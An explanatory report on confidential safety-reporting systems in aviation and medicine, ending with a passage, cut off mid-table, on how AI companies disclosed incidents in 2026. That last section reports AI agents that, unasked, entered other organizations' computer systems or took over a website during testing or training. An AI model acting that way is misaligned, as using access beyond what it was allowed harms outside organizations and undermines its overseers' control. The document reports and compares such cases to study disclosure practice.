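In April 2024, a pilot landing at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, got a collision alert about a helicopter roughly 300 feet below. Air traffic control had not warned the crew, and the pilot never saw the helicopter. The pilot reported the event to NASA and suggested better separation between landing airplanes and helicopters flying along the Potomac River.

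Anyone can file such a report, online or by mail. An identification strip at the top of the form has the sender's name and contact details. An analyst can telephone the sender with questions until NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back, usually without keeping a copy. The report is therefore confidential at first and close to anonymous once the strip is returned.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event and choose which need detailed study. For those, they add standard codes so that researchers can search for similar events, and they remove anything that could identify the people involved. The edited accounts go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took over.

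When a report describes a hazard too urgent to wait for the database, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix the problem. It issued 36 alerts in February 2026. NASA has no authority to order a repair, but after one alert, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. After another, an FAA office found that two of its charts showed aircraft circling in different directions while waiting at a navigation beacon, and arranged a correction. NASA also publishes a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, with excerpts from reports and the lessons pilots can draw from them.

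### What the pilot gets in return

Federal rules give the sender two protections. The first restricts how the FAA may use a report and any information derived from it. The FAA may still punish a violation it learns about in some other way. For example, if a controller notices on radar that a pilot has climbed too high, the FAA can open a case without seeing the report to NASA.

The second protection, a safe harbor, covers that situation. The pilot shows the FAA the stamped strip as proof of having reported the event. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the license if the pilot meets these conditions:

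- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the competence or qualifications to fly.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of aviation law during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

A pilot can file as many reports as he likes, but the five-year condition limits how often he can avoid a penalty. The first finding of a violation stays on his record even when the FAA waives the punishment, so if he commits a second violation three years later, the FAA could suspend his license.

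Confidentiality also has exceptions. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with names attached. A deliberate violation that isn't a crime stays confidential, but the pilot can't use the strip to avoid a penalty for it. The system therefore protects people best when their mistakes did little or no harm, since a pilot whose identical mistake caused a crash isn't promised confidentiality.

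### Why the reports can't count events

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports. It now generally receives over 10,000 a month, up from about 400 in the early days, though February's total was lower, at 8,846. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the February reports and mechanics sent 260, but these counts are very weak evidence of which group makes more mistakes.

Reporting is voluntary, and the FAA warns that some people have never heard of the system, that some groups have stronger motives to use it, and that people are more likely to report events they consider serious. Pilots who may have broken a rule have an extra reason to file, because they may need the strip as proof of filing. NASA does not check most accounts, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. The public database is even more selective, because it contains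 only the reports that analysts chose for detailed study. For these reasons, the FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends, though it considers them very effective for finding hazards.

Organizations still draw conclusions about safety from the number of reports. When reports surged in 2023, NASA called it a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture," according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When reports to a program for charter operators fell, the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* described the decline as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working. Both interpretations could be right, but if a rise and a fall can each count as good news, the totals can't show whether flying has become safer. The foundation seems aware of this problem, since it plans to check whether its members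 have grown tired of reporting.

### The airlines' own programs

NASA's system limits what the FAA may do to a pilot, but it does not bind the pilot's employer. Many airlines therefore run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report to a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA safety officials. The committee accepts a report if it is timely and detailed enough, and if any violation was inadvertent and did not involve gross negligence. It rejects reports that appear to involve crime, alcohol, drugs or intentional falsification. Nobody may use an accepted report as the basis for discipline. Air traffic controllers have a similar program, and both programs can pass reports on to NASA.

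The committee has an advantage over NASA because its members can change how the airline trains its crews or writes its procedures. But the pilot has to trust people much closer to his job. An employee who doubts that his manager will be fair can still report to NASA.

Airlines also learn about mistakes that nobody reports. In flight operations quality assurance, an airline's software searches recorder data from ordinary flights for signs of trouble, such as a collision alert or a landing approach that was too fast. FAA rules generally bar the agency from using this data to punish the airline or its pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The recordings are a more reliable record of speed and altitude than a pilot's memory, but they can't replace the pilot's explanation.

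Many airlines send their reports and flight data to a national program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, removes identifying details and combines the data so that each airline can compare itself with the others. Membership grew from 42 organizations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024.

The members' secrecy limits even the official crash investigators. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the 2025 collision, describes a 2012 agreement that lets the NTSB request the program's data only for specific US airline accidents. Each request needs approval from the program's executive board, and the NTSB may not publish what it receives without the board's permission. Airlines may share more because of these terms. But an outsider who suspects that the data would embarrass the airlines can't check,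 and neither can the NTSB without the board's approval.

### When crash victims ask for the reports

A promise from the FAA and an airline does not bind the family of someone who died in a crash. Two federal trial courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether families can obtain employees' safety reports.

The first case followed the crash of an American Airlines jet into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The plaintiffs asked for reports that the airline's pilots had filed under its safety action program. In 1997 a federal court in Florida recognized a qualified privilege for the reports, which plaintiffs could overcome by showing a strong enough need. The judge worried that pilots would stop reporting if their accounts were used in lawsuits.

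In August 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. Comair asked for the same privilege to keep voluntary safety reports from plaintiffs, and in 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused. Congress had already barred the FAA from disclosing voluntary safety information but had not stopped plaintiffs from getting it from an airline, and the judge declined to add that protection.

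Neither ruling binds other courts, so a pilot who files a report today can't know whether a plaintiff will read it. Yet pilots have kept reporting. Between February 2020 and October 2024, airline employees filed 16,116 safety action reports related to Reagan National alone. That total doesn't show how much the reports left out, but it suggests that pilots will accept some risk of a lawsuit if their employer and regulator keep their promises. Pilots also have less to fear from a damages suit than their airline does, since the airline would normally pay.

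### Europe's compulsory reports

The American programs described so far are mostly voluntary. The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers to report specified occurrences that may pose a significant safety risk. They have 72 hours to report, and their organization then has 72 hours to notify the national authority. People can report other events voluntarily. If an organization finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within thirty days of the report and should normally finish its analysis within three months.

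The regulation makes just culture a legal duty in order to keep compulsory reports candid. Employers may not penalize workers for what they report, except in cases of willful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Governments must not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law can override this protection. Each organization must write its own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives. Workers who think their employer has broken those rules can complain to a body their country designates.

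National databases must not contain the personal details of people who report. NASA makes its de-identified reports public, but under the EU's rules authorities share details only with each other and with approved organizations, while the public gets summaries. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to Dutch broadcasters seeking official information connected with Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014. It held that neither the public nor the media had a right to see the reported information in any form.

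The regulation does little to reduce suspicion of a cover-up. In the MH17 case, for example, people wanted to know what authorities had heard about the danger before 298 people died, but the law that protected the reports also prevented journalists from finding out.

### How the NTSB investigates in public

The NTSB deals with suspicion by publishing most of its evidence. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, chairwoman Jennifer Homendy's 2026 statement to Congress, describes the NTSB as an independent federal agency that establishes the facts and probable cause of civil aviation accidents. It does not regulate airlines or run air traffic control, so it can blame the FAA without blaming itself. The airline, the manufacturer, the unions and the FAA can contribute experts to an investigation, but they can't send lawyers or insurers, and the board's members decide the cause.

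The public file of evidence on the Washington collision runs to more than 19,000 pages, including testimony from a July 2025 hearing, so readers can compare the board's conclusions with the evidence. Homendy also gave a congressional committee the full analysis before the formatted report came out. The Marine Corps, by contrast, sends congressional requests for its privileged reports to lawyers.

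Federal law bars plaintiffs from using any part of the board's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages. Families may use the investigators' factual reports, but they must prove fault from the underlying evidence, much as a military widow must. The airline and the manufacturer can therefore help investigators with less fear that the board's opinion will decide a lawsuit against them.

Cockpit voice recordings have special rules because pilots agreed to work beside a microphone and the recordings may contain their last words. The NTSB cannot release the audio, but it must publish a transcript of the relevant parts, normally at a public hearing or when it releases most of the factual reports. A judge can let the parties to a lawsuit hear a recording if they could not get a fair trial with only the transcript and other evidence, but the judge must restrict how they use it.

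At the board meeting on the Washington collision, investigators played the air traffic control audio but showed the cockpit conversation only as text, according to the investigator in charge's slides, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Banning, 2026). The controller had told the helicopter crew that the airliner was "circling" to another runway, and later told them to pass behind it. The text was enough to establish that the crew heard neither message in full, because of poor reception and a blocked transmission.

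The investigation also suggests that an open inquiry can get candid testimony but may lose some from people who still have to work for the organization under investigation. The controller told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" ten to fifteen minutes before the collision, though saying so was hardly in his interest, and the board published his words. But some of the FAA's air traffic staff feared retaliation, and several spoke only because they had retired or soon would. One safety specialist waited until her retirement was final before describing mandatory reports that nobody had filed. At the hearing, the board separated managers from their subordinates because it worried that the managers' presence was influencing the answers.

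### The collision near Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on a charted path called Route 4. PSA Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet operating for American Airlines, was turning to land on runway 33 at Reagan National. The helicopter's instructor pilot told the controller he could see the jet, but he had probably mistaken other lights for it. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the route's 200-foot limit, and all 67 people aboard died.

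A helicopter flying at the 200-foot limit over the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33. Investigators then looked for earlier warnings in the existing data. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted, so the NTSB formed a group to examine each source. The sources cover different periods and define a close encounter differently, so their figures can't be added together.

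| Source | Close encounters near the airport | Who had access before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Airline employees' safety action reports | 85 reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and the national data-sharing program |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 reports, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA and the data-sharing program |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 reports, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA and the data-sharing program |
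| NASA's public database | 33 reports, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |
| Radar analysis by the data-sharing program | 15,214 events within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA and the data-sharing program |
| FAA traffic-flow data | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA |

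The radar total is less alarming than it sounds, because many of these aircraft may have been following an accepted procedure in which one pilot watches the other aircraft and stays clear of it. Radar does not show whether a pilot was doing so. But in 85 of the 15,214 events, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically, and the airplane was landing each time. (The number of employee reports was also 85, by coincidence.) NASA's database contained fewer than one report a year, so it could have alerted a reader to the hazard but could not have shown how often it occurred.

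### Why nobody acted

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at Reagan National formed a working group with helicopter operators. The group proposed moving Route 4 or eliminating the part beside the airport. It also asked the FAA to mark places with a high collision risk on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused to mark them because its charting rules reserved "hotspots" for hazards on the ground. Members of the group recalled getting little explanation for why their proposals to move the route failed.

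The FAA's air traffic organization had access to almost all the relevant data but did not combine it. One automated system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether people had followed the rules, and did not normally look for voluntary reports about the same events. The FAA used its traffic-flow data mainly to study efficiency. It had no standard definition of when aircraft were too close, and it could not produce records of the annual helicopter chart reviews that its own rules required.

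One common safety measure made Reagan National look fairly safe because it left out conflicts close to the runway. It counts how often collision-avoidance equipment on airliners orders pilots to climb or descend. This happened 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with a national average of 21.7, but the equipment stops giving these orders below 900 feet as an airplane descends. Milder alerts continue at lower altitudes, though about half the airliners using the airport were not set up to save them.

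PSA Airlines reviewed its employees' reports and its flight data, but it could not see the FAA's radar-based counts. Its information from the data-sharing program arrived three to six months late. The airline had identified hazards on the ground at Reagan National but had not noticed an increased risk of collision with helicopters.

The Army knew even less, since it had no program for analyzing its helicopters' routine flight data and did not belong to the data-sharing program. Pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash, although they told investigators they felt comfortable raising concerns. The NTSB could not establish why. Fear of punishment does not seem to explain it, so a stronger promise of confidentiality might have made little difference. A helicopter crew could also trigger an airliner's alert without knowing it, and the FAA had no process for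 telling them afterward. When one helicopter operator learned about its part in such events, it changed its procedures.

Secrecy kept useful data from PSA and made the pattern harder for outsiders to notice, but it was only part of the problem. The FAA already had access to most of the evidence, and its own controllers had told it which route was dangerous. Protecting the people who reported did not oblige anyone to respond to their reports. The NTSB's probable causes included the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. The NTSB also faulted the helicopter crew's efforts to stay clear of the jet, the tower's work that night, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors.

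### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and create a public database of such encounters and their locations. It did not recommend publishing pilots' confidential reports. Radar tracks, like the AI engineer's logs, are part of the factual record, and the FAA can publish them without any witness having to confess to anything. With the database, outsiders could count the encounters themselves while pilots' explanations stayed confidential.

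The board also recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision or a collision-avoidance alert, while the data still exists. It asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit whether air traffic facilities share safety data with outside organizations and to publish the results. It wanted an independent panel to review the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organization. For the Army, it recommended a program to monitor helicopter flight data and a survey to find out why pilots were not filing reports.

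The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations. In March 2025, six weeks after the collision, it urgently asked the FAA to close the dangerous stretch of Route 4 when airplanes were using the conflicting runway. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from the chart altogether, more than a decade after the controllers first proposed a change. Progress on the final report's 50 recommendations has been slower. *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, July 27, 2026) said that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to being fixed, and that Congress had left for its August recess without acting on a final bill.

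## What happened when medicine made error reports confidential?

A nurse's incident report often describes an injury to a patient who wants to know what happened and may sue over the answer, whereas pilots who report to NASA are usually describing flights that landed safely. In 2005 the US Congress gave hospitals a strong legal privilege for their error reports. Courts have disagreed ever since about which documents it covers, and federal inspectors have found that hospitals still fail to record much of the harm their care causes. England also protects what people tell its national investigators, but it requires hospitals to give injured patients the facts. Some American hospitals do this voluntarily and also offer compensation.

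### How a hospital's report becomes protected

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. It called for a system to collect and study error reports, and Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a painkiller. The patient's chart shows the drug, the dose and the time. The nurse tells the hospital's safety team that the pump's screen makes the decimal point hard to see, and that the ward was two people short that night. The team writes an analysis and sends it, with her statement, to a patient safety organization, which collects reports from hospitals and advises them on preventing errors. The government lists only organizations that work mainly on patient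 safety, have contracts with more than one healthcare provider, and disclose their financial ties to those providers. Health insurers can't qualify.

Under the act, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, the nurse's statement and the team's analysis are now "patient safety work product". The patient's lawyers can't obtain them in a lawsuit, journalists can't get them through freedom of information requests, and a licensing board can't use them to discipline the nurse. The hospital may not fire her or deny her a promotion because she reported in good faith, and she can sue for her job and back pay if it does. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material faces a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation.

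The U.S. Code allows a few exceptions to confidentiality. Prosecutors can use the material in a criminal case if a judge first reads it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, is relevant, and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Hospitals and patient safety organizations can share de-identified reports, including through a national network of databases.

The privilege does not cover the patient's chart, bills, or other original records. It also does not cover information that the hospital collects separately for another purpose, even if the hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organization. Anyone may still analyze the same event again. The injured patient can therefore hire an expert to read the chart and work out that the dose was wrong, but may never learn that the hospital's own staff blamed the pump.

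A hospital gets this privilege for a document by preparing it for a patient safety organization and sending it there, whereas the military privilege depends on an explicit promise to a particular witness. Hospital managers therefore have considerable control over what becomes secret, and a motive to send more documents than lawmakers intended.

The government tried to limit this. It explained in a 2008 rule (Federal Register, 2008) that hospitals still had to meet their other reporting duties, using unprotected information. The Department of Health and Human Services issued further guidance in *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016). The department was concerned that some hospitals kept legally required records only in their protected systems and then refused to release them. According to the trade publication HealthExec, the guidance also made clear that hospitals can't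 use the act to stop patients who believe they were harmed from getting records about their care.

### Florida's right to know

A year before Congress acted, more than 80 percent of Florida's voters approved the opposite policy. Amendment 7 gives patients a right to see any record that a hospital makes or receives in the course of business about an "adverse medical incident", which includes events that could have caused an injury but did not. Patients can also ask for records of incidents that happened to other people.

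Jean Charles Jr. used the amendment after his sister Marie suffered a severe neurological injury, which he blamed on negligence at Southern Baptist Hospital in Jacksonville. He asked for the hospital's incident records starting three years before her treatment. The hospital released reports that state law required and two internal "occurrence reports" about Marie. It withheld other occurrence reports because staff had entered them in the system it used for reporting to its patient safety organization. The family already had the hospital's reports on Marie's case, so the dispute was mainly about whether they could look for a pattern in other incidents.

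A state appeals court ruled for the hospital in 2015. The day before the Florida Supreme Court was to hear the case, both sides asked to drop it. The justices refused, partly because the appeals court's ruling would have kept binding trial judges across the state. In January 2017 they ruled five to two for the family, as WUSF (2017), a Florida public broadcaster, reported. Justice Barbara Pariente (2017), in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc.*, wrote that a hospital could not shield documents by its "unilateral decision of where to place" them. Florida law already required hospitals to create and keep incident reports, so the reports did not exist only for the patient safety organization.

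Five years later a hospital won a similar dispute. Jade Wiles's son had trouble breathing when he was born at Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare and needed resuscitation. An employee wrote a safety report twelve days later. Doctors later diagnosed the boy with cerebral palsy, and his parents sued and asked for the report. In *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles*, Judge Nordby (2022) gave two reasons for keeping it confidential. Tallahassee Memorial had sent its report to a patient safety organization, which Southern Baptist had not done. State law also had not required the report, because nobody had diagnosed a brain or spinal injury when the employee wrote it.

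The appeals court asked the Florida Supreme Court to decide whether federal law protected the report and, if so, whether that law overrode Amendment 7. In *Initial Brief of Petitioners*, the family's lawyers, Newmark, Roberts and Leeder (2023), argued that the hospital had admitted creating the report to comply with Florida's rules. That would give the report a second purpose, the same problem that had defeated Southern Baptist's claim.

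Under the second reason in the Wiles ruling, a family whose child has an obvious brain injury at birth may be able to read the hospital's report, while a family whose child's injury becomes apparent a year later may not, even if the two reports contain the same kind of information. Families can't tell whether a withheld report contains a colleague's frank opinion or facts missing from the chart, but a judge can read the report and find out. In the Wiles case, both the trial court and the appeals court received the report under seal.

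Amendment 7 also has a drawback. Because it covers near misses, a Florida nurse who catches her own mistake in time has to consider that another patient's lawyer might later use her report to show that the hospital was careless.

### How much harm do hospitals record?

Protecting reports is useful only if people write them. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services has twice checked whether hospitals record harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. Both studies began with patients' medical records rather than incident reports, so they could find injuries nobody had reported.

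HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders checked each patient's records for signs of possible harm and sent 420 cases to doctors, who identified 302 harmful events. The events, some of them unavoidable, ranged from temporary injuries that needed treatment to deaths. Inspectors then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system contained the event. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems contained 40 of them, or 14 percent. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability.

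The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025.

| | October 2008 discharges | October 2018 discharges |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harmful events that reviewers found | 302 | 299 |
| Events for which hospitals answered | 293 | 266 |
| Events that hospitals had captured | 40 (14 percent) | 94 (35 percent) |
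| What counted as capture | An entry in an incident reporting system | An entry in an incident reporting system or another surveillance system |

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals had missed 49 percent of harm events. Inspectors could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16 percent. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, Deputy Inspector General Ann Maxwell (2025) wrote that the figures suggested improvement since the earlier study.

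Much of the apparent gain may have come from better searching rather than from staff who felt safer about speaking. The later study counted more kinds of record. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54 percent) or through real-time patient monitoring (40 percent). The timing is consistent with an effect of the 2005 act, since the first group of patients left hospital a month before the government published its final rule on patient safety organizations and the second group left a decade after. But neither study compared hospitals that used these organizations with hospitals that did not.

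The first study may also have made hospitals look worse than they were. It acknowledged that some hospitals might have withheld reports because they worried about confidentiality and liability, or lost track of them in the two years before the inspectors asked.

Patients were not much safer either. Inspectors found harm in 27 percent of the patients from 2008 and 25 percent of those from 2018. They judged that better care could have prevented 43 percent of the harmful events in 2018.

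### Why staff did not report

Hospital administrators thought most of the unreported events in the first study were missed because staff had not realized there was anything to report. These events made up 62 percent of all harmful events in the sample. Often nobody had made a visible mistake, the injury was a known side effect, or that kind of injury happened so often that staff had stopped noticing it. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter-related injuries. Administrators at 34 hospitals told the inspectors they wanted staff to report all harm, but none of those hospitals kept a list of reportable events.

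Another 25 percent of the harm was of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported in these cases. Administrators suspected that staff had been too busy or had assumed a colleague would do it. If staff had reported all of these events, the share of harm reported would have risen from 14 to 38 percent.

The administrators did not list fear of punishment as a reason, but that is weak evidence that staff were unafraid. The inspectors asked managers why other people had stayed silent, and a nurse who was afraid of her manager would be unlikely to have told him. Still, confidentiality would not have helped much with the catheter injuries, because a nurse who doesn't regard an infection as an incident won't report it, even confidentially.

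The same problem appeared in the 2025 study. In 46 percent of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, and in another 18 percent the hospital did not normally record that type of event. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm. HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions, and the agencies accepted this. The office also recommended that hospital inspectors prioritize the rule requiring hospitals to track and learn from harm, but it closed that recommendation as unimplemented in November 2025.

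The reports that staff did file often changed little. In the first study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after five. In the second, inspectors had enough information about 48 events to see what followed. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and 11 led to improvements such as staff training.

### What reached the regulators

Many states also require hospitals to report serious harm to a government agency. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* found that 12 percent of harmful events among the 2008 patients met a state's reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only 1 percent of all harmful events. Most of the unreported events that met the requirements had never entered the hospitals' own reporting systems. The inspectors concluded that the hospitals had probably failed to notice these events rather than chosen to conceal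 them.

That explanation fits the later study less well, because Maxwell looked only at events the hospitals had captured. State or federal rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events, but hospitals reported only five. States should have received eight reports but got one. Two of the events not reported to states had contributed to patients' deaths, including one in which surgery for dying intestinal tissue came five days late. Some staff had misread the rules, and others could not say whether anyone had filed a report. The sample is small, and none of this proves concealment, but a legal duty to report did not ensure that hospitals reported.

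The government's inspectors could not count how many of these injuries hospitals had reported to patient safety organizations, because the 2005 act protects that information too, according to a footnote in Maxwell's memo. Congress had built the reporting system to learn from such injuries, but even its own government's auditor could not measure how many reached it. NASA publishes monthly totals and a database of de-identified reports. Congress could have protected nurses' statements and still required each patient safety organization to publish such counts.

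### What the injured person is owed

In the disputes over military and aviation reports, the people asking for information are often relatives, manufacturers or journalists. In a hospital, the patient usually has the strongest claim to the facts and may need them to choose further treatment. A patient who received ten times the right dose needs to know that day, whatever a court later decides about the nurse's statement.

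The US privilege allows hospitals to tell a patient what happened, since the facts are in her chart, but doesn't require them to. In the 2018 sample, hospitals disclosed only about a third of the harmful events to the affected patients, according to Periop Leader (2025), a newsletter for managers of surgical departments. Patients who know what happened can also add to the record. Wei and Heim cite an emergency room study in which reports from patients and their families helped identify incidents.

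England makes telling the patient a legal duty. Since November 2014, regulations have imposed a "duty of candour" on National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, and the government extended it to other registered care providers in 2015. It applies when something unintended or unexpected in a patient's care causes, or could still cause, at least moderate harm. The provider must tell the patient or family as soon as reasonably practicable, give a truthful account of what it knows, say what it will investigate, and apologize. It must also put this in writing and later share what it finds. The duty falls on the organization rather than on individual staff. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, can prosecute providers that fail to notify patients.

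A separate law, the Health and Care Act 2022, protects people who talk to England's national safety investigators. It created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work in October 2023. HSSIB studies safety problems in healthcare and publishes reports, but does not assign blame. Under the act's "safe space" rules, disclosing what witnesses tell HSSIB is generally a crime. The High Court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the risk of deterring future witnesses and the harm to patient safety. HSSIB may also pass on information to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients.

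The two laws can work together because they bind different organizations. The hospital still has the chart and must tell the patient what happened, even if an HSSIB investigator has promised to protect a nurse's explanation of why it happened. But HSSIB investigates only a small number of subjects. Hospitals carry out most investigations themselves, without a statutory safe space, so a nurse speaking to her own hospital's investigator has much less protection than one speaking to HSSIB.

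The same division would work for the freight bookings. The AI company would promptly tell the shipping firm, as the injured party, about the bookings and its efforts to cancel them, but could keep the engineer's statement confidential.

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash, a doctor and NHS chair, found that too many organizations had overlapping responsibilities for patient safety in England. She recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission as a separate branch, and the government accepted her recommendations. An act of Parliament established HSSIB, so ministers need new legislation to abolish it.

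The merger could save money and make it easier to act on HSSIB's findings. But the Commission enforces the duty of candour and can prosecute hospitals, so one organization would both promise witnesses confidentiality and punish their employers. American aviation separated these roles when the FAA handed its confidential reports to NASA. A legal barrier inside the Commission might give interviews the same formal protection, but nurses would have to trust it before they spoke openly.

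### When hospitals told patients the truth and offered to pay

Hospital lawyers long advised doctors to say little after an injury, for fear that an admission would invite a lawsuit. The University of Michigan Health System began testing the opposite approach in 2001. It investigated injuries, told patients what it found, and offered compensation when its care had been unreasonable. When it thought the care had been sound, it explained why and defended itself in court if necessary.

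*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman, Boothman and colleagues, 2010) compared the university's records from before and after the program was fully running, using data from 1995 to 2007.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
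| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The university's average monthly liability cost, adjusted for patient numbers, fell by about 59 percent, and its spending on compensation and on legal expenses fell by similar proportions. So admitting its mistakes did not lead to a surge in lawsuits.

The study acknowledges that it could not show that honesty caused the decline. It followed one health system over time, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The university also employed its own doctors and ran its own insurance company, so it could admit fault and pay without persuading an outside insurer. Lower spending on compensation isn't necessarily good for patients, since the totals don't show whether those who settled early received a fair amount.

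A second single-hospital study, by Lambert and colleagues (2016), offers more direct evidence on internal reporting. It examined a similar program at the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago, using data from 2002 to 2014. After the program began, incident reports nearly doubled and claims fell by half. The increase in reports could mean that staff became more willing to speak up, which would suggest that candor toward patients does not have to discourage staff from reporting. But the program also encouraged staff to report, and without a comparison hospital the study could not separate the effect of that encouragement from the effect of candor.

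*Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia et al., 2018) had a stronger design. It compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that introduced such programs with trends at similar hospitals that did not. This helps to rule out changes that affected every hospital in the state, such as a general fall in lawsuits. Trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four hospitals, but most other measures did not change significantly. Liability did not get worse at any of the four.

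That result is less dramatic than Michigan's but more trustworthy. The hospitals chose to take part, and their managers may already have been committed to openness, so a trial that assigned hospitals to the program at random would give a firmer answer. Still, the finding that liability did not get worse may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to tell patients the truth, since it owes them the facts even if telling them saves no money.

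An earlier study of the same Massachusetts programs, by Mello and colleagues (2017), suggests why they were affordable. About 91 percent of the events that the hospitals reviewed did not qualify for compensation under the programs' criteria, so the hospitals owed those patients an explanation but no money. The median payment for events that did qualify was $75,000. Only 5 percent of all the events led to a claim or lawsuit.

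### Why apology laws were not enough

Most US states have passed apology laws, which prevent a patient from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence in a malpractice suit. Some of these laws also cover admissions of fault. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologize more freely and that patients would then be less inclined to sue.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, tested this with data on malpractice claims that covered about 90 percent of the country's doctors in one specialty. States passed their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes elsewhere over the same period. This supports a causal conclusion better than Michigan's before-and-after figures do, as long as claims in these states would have followed similar trends without the laws.

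Laws that keep a doctor's apology out of court did not reduce lawsuits. They made no substantial difference to surgeons' chance of facing a claim or to the average payment. Doctors who did not regularly perform surgery became more likely to face a lawsuit, and the average payment in their cases rose. The researchers suggested that an apology can alert a patient to a mistake she would not otherwise have suspected. The patient can still hire a lawyer and look for other evidence. The laws also do not require the hospital to explain what went wrong or offer her anything for the injury.

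## How have AI companies disclosed their incidents so far?

In 2026 AI companies had to decide what to tell outsiders affected by a failure, and how soon, as Michigan's hospitals had with injured patients. The best-documented cases involve AI agents that, without being asked, entered other organizations' computer systems or took over a website during testing or training. OpenAI was responsible for three of the four cases below and Google for the other. In all four, someone else told the public before the company did.

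| Case | Happened | Company found out | Affected party told | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 19; linked to Hugging Face July 20 | July 20, after Hugging Face had detected it | Unclear | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10, in the same email | September 24 by the prime minister |
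| OpenAI and DseWiki, a German website | May and June | Unclear | Unclear | European Commission, date undisclosed | By September 4 by outside researchers; September 5 by OpenAI |
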